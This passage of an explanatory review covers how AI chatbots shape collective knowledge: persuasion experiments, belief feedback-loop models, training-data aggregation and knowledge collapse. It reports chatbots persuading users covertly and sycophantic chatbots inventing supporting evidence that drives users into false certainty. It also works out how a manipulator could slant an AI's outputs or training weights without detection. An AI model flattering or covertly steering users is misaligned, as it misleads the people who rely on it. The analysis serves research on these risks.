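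The experiment covered one subject and used a deliberately restrained instruction. It also tested persuasion that users had not asked for, whereas reliance involves the questions people ask. The residents of the imaginary town who asked their assistant about the incinerator gave it an opportunity to persuade them, so a shortage of such opportunities would not have protected them.

Velez and colleagues also found signs of an effect that could weaken the loop. Participants whose chatbot argued covertly were slightly more likely to find it biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. If persuasion drives people away, g in the formula for the strength of a loop is negative. With g at −0.2, an initial rise in reliance shrinks by a sixth instead of growing by a quarter. But these were only stated intentions. Participants' trust in the chatbot did not fall, and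 the number of messages they sent did not fall measurably, though the researchers were paying them to use it.

Rival persuaders may also cancel each other out. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) starts from the premise that AI strengthens good and bad actors alike. AI can help a foreign intelligence service write disinformation and a candidate with little money produce campaign materials. If two campaigns with equally good chatbots reach the same voters, average opinion may not change.

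But the rivals may not be equal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports warnings that contests now decided by human skill could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. The rivals may also reach different people. If one campaign shifts half the public by 5 points and its rival shifts the other half by 5 points in the opposite direction, the average stays the same but the two halves end up 10 points apart. And some falsehoods have no organised opponent. For example, a manufacturer may have a strong motive to hide a defect before anyone else has a motive to look for it.

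Tailoring an assistant's answers to each user works against uniformity when it changes the substance of those answers. Simon and Altay find little evidence that personalised messages persuade better than general ones, but answers don't have to be more persuasive to keep users' views from converging. If an assistant gives a teacher and a farmer the same wrong figure, with a classroom example for one and a farming example for the other, they share the error and may take the two versions for separate confirmations of it.

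The sceptical case is weakest on shared errors. Simon and Altay argue that a wrong answer from a chatbot is not so different from a wrong statement by a friend or colleague, which people cope with every day without changing their political views much. That may be true for any one person, but friends make different mistakes, which largely cancel out across a population. A popular chatbot can give millions of people the same wrong answer, so an effect too small to matter to individuals can still matter to the group. In the worked illustration, even light reliance on one AI raised the crowd's error.

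Simon still worries that careless use of AI by governments, politicians and news organisations will erode public trust in them. That would weaken a society's ability to correct its errors even if chatbots persuaded nobody, because a correction achieves little if people distrust its source.

### The same mechanisms could raise collective knowledge

If people err mainly by doubting true reports, an accurate persuader they trusted would help them. Convergence can help for the same reason. When everyone comes to accept that smoking causes cancer, opinions become less varied but people are better informed.

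The worked illustration can be adapted to show how large such a gain might be. It assumed that people's own errors were independent. Suppose instead that they also have a common error with a standard deviation of 6, perhaps because they all learned the same misconception at school, and that the AI does not share it. Without the AI, the crowd's squared error is now 36 + 0.1 = 36.1. If everyone gives the AI a weight of r, it becomes

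(1 − r)² × 36.1 + r² × 16

The crowd's error is smallest, at about 11.1, when r is about 0.69. The best weight for an individual is about 0.89, and if everyone adopts it the crowd's error is about 13.2. People who rely on the AI for their own benefit now also help the group, whereas in the original example they harmed it. The gain depends on the AI being free of the common misconception, which it often will not be, because developers train models on what people write.

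The best-known evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that talking to a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in the theories. Velez and colleagues cite a running review that puts the average reduction across nine trials at 0.45 standard deviations. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the method works even when people think they are talking to a human. Simon and Altay note that the original chatbot did not change belief in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme, so these conversations do not seem to work by making people doubt everything.

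Much of a chatbot's persuasiveness appears to come from its use of facts. In a study of voters in three countries, AIhub reports, a chatbot became far less persuasive when the researchers prevented it from using facts. This suggests that truth should have an advantage, since more real facts support it. Later results make this advantage look less secure. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (2025) reports that the most persuasive chatbots in a companion study gave the most information but also the most misinformation. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite newer work by Costello and colleagues (2026) as evidence that malicious actors can use language models to promote conspiracy beliefs. A long series of apparent facts may persuade someone who does not check them. If so, the advantage of truth depends on scrutiny, which over-reliance is supposed to weaken.

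Corrections also face the delivery problem that the sceptics describe. Simon and Altay expect many conspiracy theorists to distrust chatbots, as they already distrust Wikipedia. People who give better answers with help have not necessarily learned anything. MIT Media Lab's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a four-week study in which 67 people were 21 per cent more accurate at detecting fake news when a chatbot assisted them. That figure does not measure how accurate they were on their own.

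Unlike most conspiracy theories, many political questions have no agreed answer against which to judge an AI's influence. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing that influence with the effect of deliberative polls. The organisers of such a poll survey a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The change in their answers suggests how the wider public's views would shift if people had the time and information to consider the issues. Hewitt and colleagues argue that if conversations with an AI move people in the same direction, that is some reason to regard the AI's influence as desirable.

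The researchers took 65 proposals from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and the behaviour of chatbots. They then had 4,088 US participants talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed a group of the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade, yet about 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said their views had changed. Proposals that had gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more in these conversations. The travel conversations produced no such pattern.

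But the AI conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The average gap between them had fallen by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the polls, but it was 0.03 points larger after the AI conversations, a change that could easily be due to chance. The overall spread of views had also shrunk in the polls. It grew slightly after the AI conversations, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be a reason, since a chatbot may agree with its user more readily than a political opponent would, but they did not test this.

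The six models influenced people in very similar ways, so competition between them might do little to cancel a shared slant, even if the public used all six equally. It is harder to determine whether the common direction was a good one, because a deliberative poll is a fair procedure for forming opinions, but agreement with its results does not prove that those opinions are accurate.

AI might do more good by assisting a group's discussion than by replacing it. Tessler and colleagues (2024) had a language model draft a statement of a group's common ground from its members' written opinions, then revise it in response to their criticisms. Members preferred these statements to ones by human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, see such methods as a way to avoid the cost of traditional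 deliberation, which needs venues, payments and trained facilitators. Citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members. A model can summarise and group thousands of contributions at little extra cost, and people can still make the judgements.

Enríquez and colleagues also warn that summaries by language models often underrepresent minority views. A group might then endorse a statement partly because it left out the objections, and members who had never heard them would not notice the omission. The effects also depend heavily on design. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an experiment with 527 participants, found that the form of a dialogue shaped its effect on attitudes towards political opponents. It compared adversarial debates with collaborative discussions, among other variations.

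The research organisation Forethought makes a broader case in its essay *AI for epistemics*, which describes tools that could flag misleading content anywhere online, highlight persuasive but potentially misleading language, trace a claim to its origin and show how often a public figure has been right. Someone who saw an alarming claim about a vaccine could quickly find out where it started and whether its author had a history of false alarms.

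Forethought mainly argues that feedback can improve or worsen people's reasoning. People with good tools and information can more easily recognise what would improve their reasoning, and so acquire better tools, while people with bad ones find this harder. The essay gives the Scientific Revolution as an example of improvement and cults, which often make members cut off friends and relatives who ask questions, as an example of decline. AI adds further feedback loops, because the accuracy of its output affects the accuracy of the text that later models learn from. Early systems also shape users' expectations, which influence what companies can sell.

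Other forces tend to keep a society's collective knowledge from becoming very good or very bad. Someone who spreads lies on a large scale has always needed willing helpers, and bigger lies provoke more opposition. People who lose trust in their sources also invent new ways of checking claims. Forethought thinks AI could weaken both restraints, because machines can replace the helpers and the information environment may change faster than people can adapt. Forethought therefore thinks collective knowledge is fairly likely to become much better or much worse than it has ever been. It adds in a footnote that the bad extreme may be easier to reach than the good one.

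The essay supports these claims with reasoning and historical parallels, not measurements. Its emphasis on early choices depends on the loop's strength, because a small initial difference would decide the outcome only if g were close to 1 or above it.

### Where these views part from the amplification view

Most of the disagreement is over four questions. One is whether reliance makes people easier to persuade. The amplification view depends on this, since otherwise over-reliance and manipulation may cause harm separately. Sceptics expect people to stay vigilant even with a familiar assistant. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, participants who trusted the chatbot beforehand changed their views somewhat more than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Those who hope to use AI to spread truth would see an opportunity as well as a danger in a public that is easier to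 persuade, because it would also be easier to correct. An experiment that used only false messages could not detect this benefit.

Whether shared use makes errors converge is a separate question from whether it makes opinions converge. Hewitt and colleagues found that six models had similar average effects and that the spread of opinions did not shrink, but neither result shows how many people ended up with the same false belief. Finding that out requires scoring people's answers against the truth. Convergence on errors would be especially harmful because people tend to treat sources with a common origin as independent, which Enríquez and colleagues call correlation neglect. Ten coworkers who all got the same wrong answer from one model might become more confident when they discovered that they agreed.

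The views also differ on whether most people's reliance on a few models helps manipulators. It lets a manipulator reach almost everyone from one place, but it may also make the manipulation easier to detect. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot tells people, so outsiders could regularly ask it the same questions and look for changes. This would be easier with five popular models than with thousands of small publishers, and a company that corrected an error in one of those models would correct it for all its users. This is less reassuring if the manipulator is the company itself, or if the slant appears only in conversations with particular people.

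The widest disagreement is over whether the three effects form a complete feedback loop. On the amplification view, persuasion and flattery bring people back, and the beliefs they take away eventually reach the next model through its training data. The sceptics' best reply is that people who notice a slant may leave. If they left before the assistant's claims had spread far enough to influence later models, all three effects could exist without forming a loop. Forethought thinks the loop does form but could improve a society as well as harm it. To find out whether it forms, researchers would have to follow the same people, and successive versions of the models they use, through several rounds of training.

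## Models of belief passing back and forth between people and an AI

Mathematical models can show what would happen if people and an AI kept learning from each other, but they cannot establish that this happens. In one recent model, people and the AI mistake their own beliefs, repeated back to them, for new evidence and become far too certain. In another recent model, everyone averages what they hear, and the AI changes whose information counts most. Neither model includes a manipulator, but adding one is not difficult.

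### Counting the same evidence twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model N agents, one AI and N − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate the same fixed quantity, such as the average effect of a drug. In each round, every agent takes a new measurement that is noisy but right on average. An agent's private estimate is the average of its own measurements. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If one measurement has a precision of 1, a private estimate has a precision of t after t rounds.

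Each agent also has an aggregate belief, which combines its private estimate with what it hears from others. People hear only the AI, and the AI hears everyone. A person's aggregate belief in the next round is

(p × private estimate + λ₂ × Q × AI's belief) / (p + λ₂ × Q)

Here p is the precision of the person's private estimate, Q is the stated precision of the AI's belief in the last round, and λ₂ is the person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means the person accepts the stated precision in full, and a trust of 0.1 means they treat the AI's belief as if it rested on a tenth of the evidence. The person's new belief has precision p + λ₂Q. The AI combines its own estimate with everybody's beliefs in the same way, with trust λ₁ in each person.

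The AI's belief already contains what the person told it, so combining the two beliefs as if they were separate pieces of evidence counts the same information twice. Suppose Ana takes one measurement, gets 10 and tells the AI. When the AI later tells her that the answer is around 10, she counts this as confirmation and becomes surer. She reports her greater confidence to the AI, which becomes surer in turn, even though nobody has taken another measurement.

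For the whole group, the rule for precision is

qₜ₊₁ = pₜ₊₁ + W qₜ

where q lists the precision of everyone's aggregate belief, with the AI first, and p lists the precision of their private estimates. The trust matrix W records who listens to whom:

| | AI | Person 1 | Person 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI listens to | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | … |
| Person 1 listens to | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … |
| Person 2 listens to | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … |

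The beliefs themselves, each multiplied by its precision, follow the same rule. Each round therefore adds some genuine evidence and multiplies everything the agents believed before by W. Whether the effect of earlier beliefs grows or fades depends on W's largest eigenvalue, η, which is the largest factor by which W can scale a list of numbers without changing their proportions.

To find it, take a list with x for the AI and y for each person. Multiplying by W gives the AI (N − 1)λ₁y and each person λ₂x. If the proportions are to stay the same, both results must be η times the original numbers:

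(N − 1) λ₁ y = η x

λ₂ x = η y

Multiplying the first equation by λ₂ and replacing λ₂x with ηy gives (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = η². The largest eigenvalue is therefore the square root of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, and the echoes grow if

(N − 1) × (AI's trust in people) × (people's trust in AI) > 1

An echo takes two rounds to go from people to the AI and back, and each round trip multiplies it by this product. The product plays the same role as g, the strength of a loop, in the earlier formula 1 / (1 − g). With 101 agents and trust of 0.1 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. With trust of 0.12, it is 1.44, so the echoes grow by 44 per cent every two rounds.

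The theorem is that everyone's aggregate belief approaches the truth with probability 1 at or below the threshold and with probability 0 above it. The printed statement uses the symbol for the private estimate instead of the aggregate belief. This must be a slip, because the private estimate averages more and more independent measurements and so always approaches the truth, and the proof in the appendix concerns the aggregate belief. In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, the group found the truth when the product was 0.9. At 1.0 it also found the truth but became overconfident, and at 1.1 all 15 runs settled on a wrong value.

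The group gets stuck because measurements accumulate at a steady rate while the echoes grow exponentially, until one more measurement can hardly change a person's belief. In the example with trust of 0.12, the equations imply that after 50 rounds each person's belief has the stated precision of about 149,000 measurements, although all 101 agents together have taken only 5,050.

The theorem does not determine how wrong the final belief is, and in this example it is nearly right. Solving the equations gives a typical error about 4 per cent as large as that of a single measurement. Someone working alone would need roughly 650 rounds to do as well, though the group could have done so in seven by pooling its measurements honestly. The group mainly loses its ability to correct itself, because the first ten rounds have about 84 per cent of the influence on the final belief. If every measurement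 in those rounds were too high by 10, and all later ones were right on average, everyone's belief would stay about 8.4 too high however long they went on measuring.

### How much depends on the assumptions

People in this model never realise that the AI is partly repeating what they told it, which is a case of the correlation neglect described earlier. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites research on this habit and on an "illusion of consensus", in which people fail to distinguish true agreement from false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that careful reasoners who take a sycophantic AI's replies as independent evidence get no nearer to the truth on average.

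People might not keep making this mistake for ever. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether knowing about sycophancy protects people, using simulated users who reason perfectly from what they know. Each user starts out unsure about a yes-or-no fact. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence, which it either picks impartially or picks or invents to best support what the user has just said. When the chatbot always tried to support the user, half of the unsuspecting users became at least 99 per cent sure of something false within 100 rounds. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to work out how sycophantic it was, went wrong less often but were still vulnerable.

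Knowing about the echo therefore weakens this kind of loop without removing it. Chandra and colleagues mention two men whose chatbots drew them into delusions. The men's transcripts show that they came to suspect the chatbots were flattering them but carried on. Both the simulation and these cases involve one person and one chatbot. An echo that passes through millions of other users and a round of training would be harder to recognise, because nobody can see what the others told the AI.

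The proof of lock-in assumes that the product stays above 1. If people did become sceptical enough to bring it below 1, the lock-in would fade. Suppose that mutual trust in the example falls from 0.12 to 0.08 after round 50. The product is then 0.64, so the inflated precision shrinks by 36 per cent every two rounds, and by round 100 it makes up less than 1 per cent of the precision each person claims. People in the model can recover partly because each keeps a separate, uncontaminated record of their own measurements. Real people who have taken a belief from an AI may have no such record.

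The theorem also requires more trust than a figure like 0.12 suggests. At that level of mutual trust, once the echoes dominate, people give the AI's belief nearly all the weight and their own measurements almost none. In the two forecasting studies described earlier, average weights on a machine's advice ranged from 0.14 to 0.65. In the model, a steady weight of 0.55 corresponds to mutual trust of about 0.07 and a product of about 0.5, well below the threshold. The comparison is rough, because the machine's advice in those studies did not become steadily more confident, as the AI's belief does in the model.

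The model also assumes that trust doesn't shrink as the group grows, so adding people strengthens the loop. With mutual trust of 0.01, the product is only 0.01 for 101 agents but reaches the threshold for 10,001. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that trust does tend to shrink, since a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends.

Suppose the AI's total trust in its users is fixed at c and divided equally among them. Its trust in each person is then c/(N − 1), so the number of people cancels out and the condition for lock-in becomes cλ₂ > 1. If c is 1, lock-in requires people to trust the AI's evidence more than their own. If trust in each person shrinks more slowly as the group grows, for example as one over the square root of the number of people, a large enough group will still cross the threshold. The theorem's relevance to real chatbots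 therefore depends on how much more confidently a language model repeats a claim when a million people make it than when a thousand do. If its confidence hardly increases, the number of users adds little to the danger.

The model also leaves out forces that could break the loop. Qiu and colleagues name fact-checking and abilities that an AI acquires without human data, and regard their effect as an open problem. People in the model don't talk to one another. In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), users talk to one another as well as to sycophantic chatbots. That model also has tipping points, so this type of result is not limited to one set of equations.

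*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests one remedy, which is to train language models to give less weight to reports that merely pass on earlier ones. The trained models went through three rounds in which simulated people repeated an AI's claims without adding evidence, and did so more often when the AI was confident. The training reduced drift and related errors by an average of 65 to 91 per cent, depending on the model and the measure. In the lock-in model, such training would amount to lowering λ₁. The method would be harder to apply to ordinary web pages, which seldom record where their authors got an idea.

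### An AI that retrains on its users' beliefs

The second model, from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), has no measure of confidence, so nobody in it can become overconfident. Two of these researchers also worked on the separate model of knowledge collapse. The model builds on the DeGroot model, a standard account of social learning in which each person repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' beliefs. Everyone receives one noisy piece of information, called a signal, at the start and none after that.

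To this they add an AI aggregator, which averages the population's beliefs and feeds the result back. In each round after the first,

person's new belief = (1 − β) × average over neighbours + β × AI's last output

AI's new output = ρ × its last output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

The number β is a person's reliance on the AI, which can vary between people. The AI's average uses training weights, which are larger for groups that write more or are more visible online. The persistence ρ sets how fast the AI updates. The higher it is, the more the AI repeats what it said before instead of following current beliefs.

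If everyone's signal is equally reliable, the best possible estimate is the plain average of all the signals, which is the paper's efficient benchmark. The learning gap is the distance between this benchmark and the belief everyone eventually shares. Because everyone in the model ends up agreeing even without the AI, the model can show that AI can change the view people converge on, but not that it makes their views more alike.

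In an invented example, groups A and B are equally large. Everyone in A starts with a signal of 0 and everyone in B with 12, so the efficient answer is 6. People in A give a weight of 0.9 to their own group and 0.1 to B, while people in B give 0.8 to their own group and 0.2 to A.

Without AI, B listens to A twice as much as A listens to B. This gives A two thirds of the influence on the final belief and B one third, so the group settles on 4 and the learning gap is 2. Now give everyone a reliance of 0.5 and the AI a persistence of 0.5 and equal training weights. The AI's first output is the average of the original signals, 6. Meanwhile, talking to neighbours has moved A to 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 and B to 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. In the next round people start using the AI:

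A: 0.5 × (0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 9.6) + 0.5 × 6 = 4.02

B: 0.5 × (0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 9.6) + 0.5 × 6 = 6.96

AI: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 9.6) = 5.7

The AI's output has already slipped below 6, because it has retrained on beliefs that A's greater influence had distorted. Acemoglu and colleagues derive a formula for where the process ends:

consensus = (α + zT) s / (1 + sum of z), where z = (1 − ρ) α (I − (I − B)T)⁻¹

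Here α lists the training weights, T holds the weights people give their neighbours, s lists the signals, I is the identity matrix and B has each group's reliance on its diagonal. The matrix inverse adds up chains of influence of every length between neighbours. With equal training weights, z comes to 0.538 for A and 0.462 for B, and the consensus is (6 + 0.538 × 1.2 + 0.462 × 9.6) / 2, or about 5.5. Other training weights give quite different results:

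| Training weights on A and B | Consensus | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 2 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 8.3 | 2.3 |

An AI that learns mostly from A, the group that already has too much influence, makes the problem worse, while one that gives B much more weight overcorrects. In this case the AI helps if A's training weight is between about 0.23 and 0.67, and a weight of 0.45 gives exactly 6.

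Equal training weights look good here partly because the groups are the same size. In the paper's two-group version, the weights people give each other depend on the groups' sizes and how often their members meet, and the weights used here would mean that A is one and a half times as large as B. The efficient answer would then be 4.8, and a consensus of 5.5 would be only slightly closer to it than the 4 that people reach without AI.

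We don't know whether people average beliefs in this way. Two studies tested language models talking to one another, not people, and got different results. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), some models followed DeGroot's rule almost perfectly, though Mistral Large fitted it worst. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), the final beliefs barely depended on the initial ones. If human groups behaved the same way, we could predict little about a group's final belief from signals of 0 and 12.

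### Why slower updating can help

A developer rarely knows exactly how segregated a society is or which groups rely on AI most. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any training weights would improve learning across a whole range of societies. They consider a majority and a minority, with every combination of reliance in the two groups and a range of segregation, measured by how much more likely two people are to be connected if they belong to the same group. They prove that if this range is wide enough, which requires including highly segregated societies, a range of training weights improves learning in all the societies when persistence is above a threshold, but almost no choice of weights does when it is below. The threshold is at least 0.5.

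The two-group case illustrates the reason. Suppose the AI updates fast, with a persistence of 0.1. If group A's reliance on the AI is 0.9 and group B's is 0.1, the AI helps when A's training weight is between 0.25 and 0.79. If the two reliance values are swapped, the range is 0.11 to 0.47. A developer who doesn't know which group uses AI more has to stay in the overlap, 0.25 to 0.47, to be sure the AI helps. With a persistence of 0.9, the overlap is wider, from 0.32 to 0.62. In more segregated societies, the overlap for a fast AI can vanish.

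A slow AI does better because it retains more of the original signals. With equal training weights and a reliance of 0.5, raising persistence from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the consensus from 5.5 to 5.8. As persistence approaches 1, the consensus approaches 6, because the AI keeps repeating its first output and people gradually adopt it.

This remedy has no downside in the model because no new information arrives after the start. In a real epidemic, an AI that kept its initial estimates would be badly out of date a month later. The theorem is better read as an argument for preserving original, independent evidence than for training models less often. A developer could, for instance, retrain often on new measurements but rarely on people's opinions about them.

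Giving a neglected group more training weight does not always improve learning. If both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority is twice as large as the minority, a training weight above 0.8 on the majority always makes learning worse, and the harm grows with segregation. But weighting the minority more heavily than the majority helps only at intermediate levels of segregation, even when reliance on the AI is low. In a well-mixed society it overcorrects, and in a very segregated one the groups talk too little to limit the AI's bias towards the minority.

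### One global AI or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global aggregator with local ones, such as a community newspaper or a specialised AI. They assume two topics and two groups, with each group informed about only one topic. Each local aggregator trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. They prove that local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having none, and that replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

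The earlier numbers illustrate the proof. Suppose the right answer is 12 on both topics, group A knows the first and B the second, and people who know nothing about a topic start at 0. Without any AI, the consensus is 8 on the first topic and 4 on the second. A global AI with equal training weights gives 6.5 and 5.5. Whatever training weights it uses, the two answers always add up to 12, because any influence A gains on the first topic it also gains on the second, where it is ignorant. Suppose instead that each topic has a local aggregator with a persistence of 0.5, on which the informed group has a reliance of 0.5 and the other group 0.3. The answers are then about 10.9 and 9.8, which add up to much more than 12, so no global AI can match them on both topics.

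Much of this advantage comes from how the model treats ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about a topic counts as believing 0, and a global AI averages that in as though it were an opinion. A local aggregator does better because it leaves these people out. A global AI could do the same if it gave more weight to engineers on questions about bridges and to nurses on questions about hospital wards, but the paper assumes that its training weights are the same on every topic. The result therefore supports taking account of who knows what as much as it supports having many separate AIs.

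### Adding a manipulator

Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Acemoglu and colleagues model someone who slants the AI on purpose, so the following calculations extend their work. Suppose first that in every round of the lock-in model, a manipulator makes the AI report a belief 1 unit higher than the one it computed. People move towards the slanted report and pass their new beliefs back to the AI, which then adds the slant again.

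| Mutual trust, with 101 agents | Strength of the loop | Long-run shift in people's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.08 | 0.64 | 1.85 |
| 0.12 | 1.44 | No limit |

Raising mutual trust from 0.05 to 0.08 makes the same manipulation almost five times as effective. Trust and manipulation therefore interact in the strict sense, and below the threshold their interaction follows the formula 1 / (1 − g). Above the threshold, beliefs eventually rise by about 1 unit every two rounds while the manipulation continues. After it stops, the shift in beliefs fades by about 36 per cent every two rounds if trust is 0.08, but remains if trust is 0.12.

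In the aggregator model, the same slant raises everyone's belief by 0.25 per round if reliance and persistence are both 0.5. The rise has no limit because no new evidence arrives to counter it. Raising persistence to 0.9 slows the rise to about 0.08 per round.

A manipulator could also change how much weight the AI's training gives to each group, without altering the AI's output directly. Acemoglu and colleagues note that a platform may deliberately reweight groups, though they do not study anyone who does so to mislead. Changing the weights in the two-group case from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.8 moves the consensus from 5.5 to 8.3. The training data still contains only what real people believe, so a fact-checker looking for planted falsehoods would find none. Slower updating can reduce accidental distortion, but it makes this kind of manipulation more effective if the manipulator acts early.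 With a persistence of 0.9, the consensus is 9.2, because the AI's biased initial belief changes slowly.

Beliefs that rise without limit are a sign that something is missing from both extended models. People whose own measurements average 100 would surely become suspicious if the AI told them 150. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, provide the nearest published version of a biased AI in a network, and they keep people tied to their original opinions. In their model an AI rewrites the posts that people send one another. Each person's new opinion is

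λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the rewritten opinions they see

where λ now stands for stubbornness, not trust. In the simplest version, the AI moves every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point of its own. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare it to an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everybody and never changes their mind.

For example, suppose that opinions run from 0 to 1, everyone starts at 0.5, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 1. Each rewritten post at first differs from the original by 0.05. If stubbornness is 0.2, opinions settle at about 0.64, a shift of 0.14, because people respond to one another's rewritten posts and the AI then rewrites their responses. If stubbornness is 0.5, the final shift is just under 0.05, so the network no longer amplifies the bias. How far a slanted AI can move a population depends heavily on how much people keep returning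 to something the AI has not altered.

The bias in this model can arise without a manipulator. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models to draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics without changing their meaning. The models often shifted the opinion anyway, and models from different companies tended to shift it in similar directions. An operator can also introduce a bias. The researchers recreated a feature of the social network X that lets users ask the chatbot Grok to explain a post. On abortion, Grok supplied context that agreed with the post more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones. The researchers traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions to the model.

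## Models of effort, learning and the stock of shared knowledge

The lock-in and AI-aggregator models assume that people get information without effort. In reality, people have to work to find things out, and someone who can ask a chatbot may not bother. That work often helps others too, as when a programmer solves a problem and posts the solution online. Several models describe what happens to shared knowledge when people do less of this work.

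### How better advice can shrink the common stock

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model of knowledge collapse is the most widely discussed. It concerns decisions that need two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, has to know about diseases in general and about her patient. When she works on a difficult case, she mainly learns about that patient, but she also adds a little to general medical knowledge. AI can advise her about the patient, which makes her own effort less necessary. In the basic version of the model, AI never adds to general knowledge.

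In each period everyone makes two guesses. One is about a general quantity, which is the same for everybody and drifts over time, as medicine does when new diseases appear. The other is about a personal quantity, which differs between people and is new each time. A guess is right if it falls within 1 unit of the truth. Precision, as before, is 1 divided by the variance of the error, and a guess with precision p is right with probability

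G(p) = 2Φ(√p) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. G rises quickly at first and then levels off near 1.

Let X be the precision of the community's general knowledge, which is the shared stock, and Y the precision of a person's knowledge of her own case. If she puts in effort e, her expected payoff is

A × G(X) + B × G(X) × G(Y) − e^α / α

A is the value of getting only the general guess right, and B is the extra value of getting both right. The personal guess is worth nothing alone, because a list of symptoms is no use to someone who knows nothing about disease. The last term is the cost of effort, and the exponent α, which is always above 1, sets how steeply that cost rises. Her personal knowledge is

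Y = s + k e + τ

where s is what she knew beforehand, k is what a unit of effort teaches her, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice. The shared stock follows the law of motion

1 / (next period's X) = 1 / (X + m e) + d

where m e is what the community adds when everyone puts in effort e, and d measures how fast the general quantity drifts. If nobody makes any effort, the drift wears the stock away.

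No single contribution noticeably changes the stock of general knowledge, X, so nobody works harder to add to it. Good advice reduces effort because it already tells people most of what they would learn through that effort. A smaller stock also reduces effort, because understanding their own case is worth less to people when their general guess is probably wrong. Less effort now therefore means less general knowledge later, which discourages effort further.

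People in the model give the AI's advice exactly the weight its accuracy warrants, so they are not over-relying on it. The harm comes from losing the shared knowledge that their work would have produced as a by-product.

The following table shows the steady state of these equations for an invented community with A = 0, B = 1, α = 2, s = 1, k = 1, m = 10 and d = 0.25.

| Precision of AI advice | Effort | Shared stock | General guess right | Personal guess right | Payoff |
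|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.171 | 1.90 | 83% | 72% | 0.585 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 1.40 | 76% | 85% | 0.646 |
| 2 | 0.034 | 1.01 | 69% | 92% | 0.630 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.73 | 61% | 95% | 0.579 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.37 | 45% | 99% | 0.448 |

Suppose advice with a precision of 3 reaches a community that has had none. The payoff first rises from 0.585 to about 0.79, because people have good advice and still have the old stock of shared knowledge. Effort then falls to about a tenth of its former level and the stock shrinks by about 60 per cent. The payoff ends slightly below where it began, so a study of only the first few months would find the gain and miss the later decline.

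Raising the precision from 3 to 5 does further damage because the general guess gets much worse, while the personal guess, already right 95 per cent of the time, can improve only slightly. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in general, given a mild condition on how much people know beforehand, better advice lowers the long-run payoff once precision passes some level. The payoff approaches zero as the advice approaches perfection.

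### When the stock collapses completely

In this example the stock recovers if the AI disappears, but under other conditions it may not. Suppose the stock has become very small. The chance of a right general guess is then roughly proportional to √X, and so is the return on effort. People choose e so that e^(α − 1) is proportional to that return, which gives

effort people make ∝ X^(1 / (2(α − 1)))

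effort needed to maintain the stock ∝ X²

The stock shrinks to zero if the effort people make falls faster than the effort needed. This happens when 1/(2(α − 1)) is greater than 2, so collapse is a stable state if α − 1 is below 1/4.

With α = 1.2, halving a small stock cuts people's effort by 82 per cent, but the effort needed to maintain what remains falls by only 75 per cent, so the stock keeps shrinking. With α = 1.5, people cut their effort by only 50 per cent, so a small stock grows back. For a small stock to keep shrinking, the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), has to exceed 4. This would be a very strong response, because people would have to cut their effort by more than 4 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in the return on it.

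When effort is that elastic, the community can have a tipping point. It settles at a large stock of shared knowledge if it starts above that point and loses all of it if it starts below. More precise advice raises the tipping point. If precision passes a critical level, the large-stock state disappears and the long-run stock drops suddenly to zero. More effective pooling of what people learn always raises the payoff and makes collapse less likely.

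### Limiting the precision of advice

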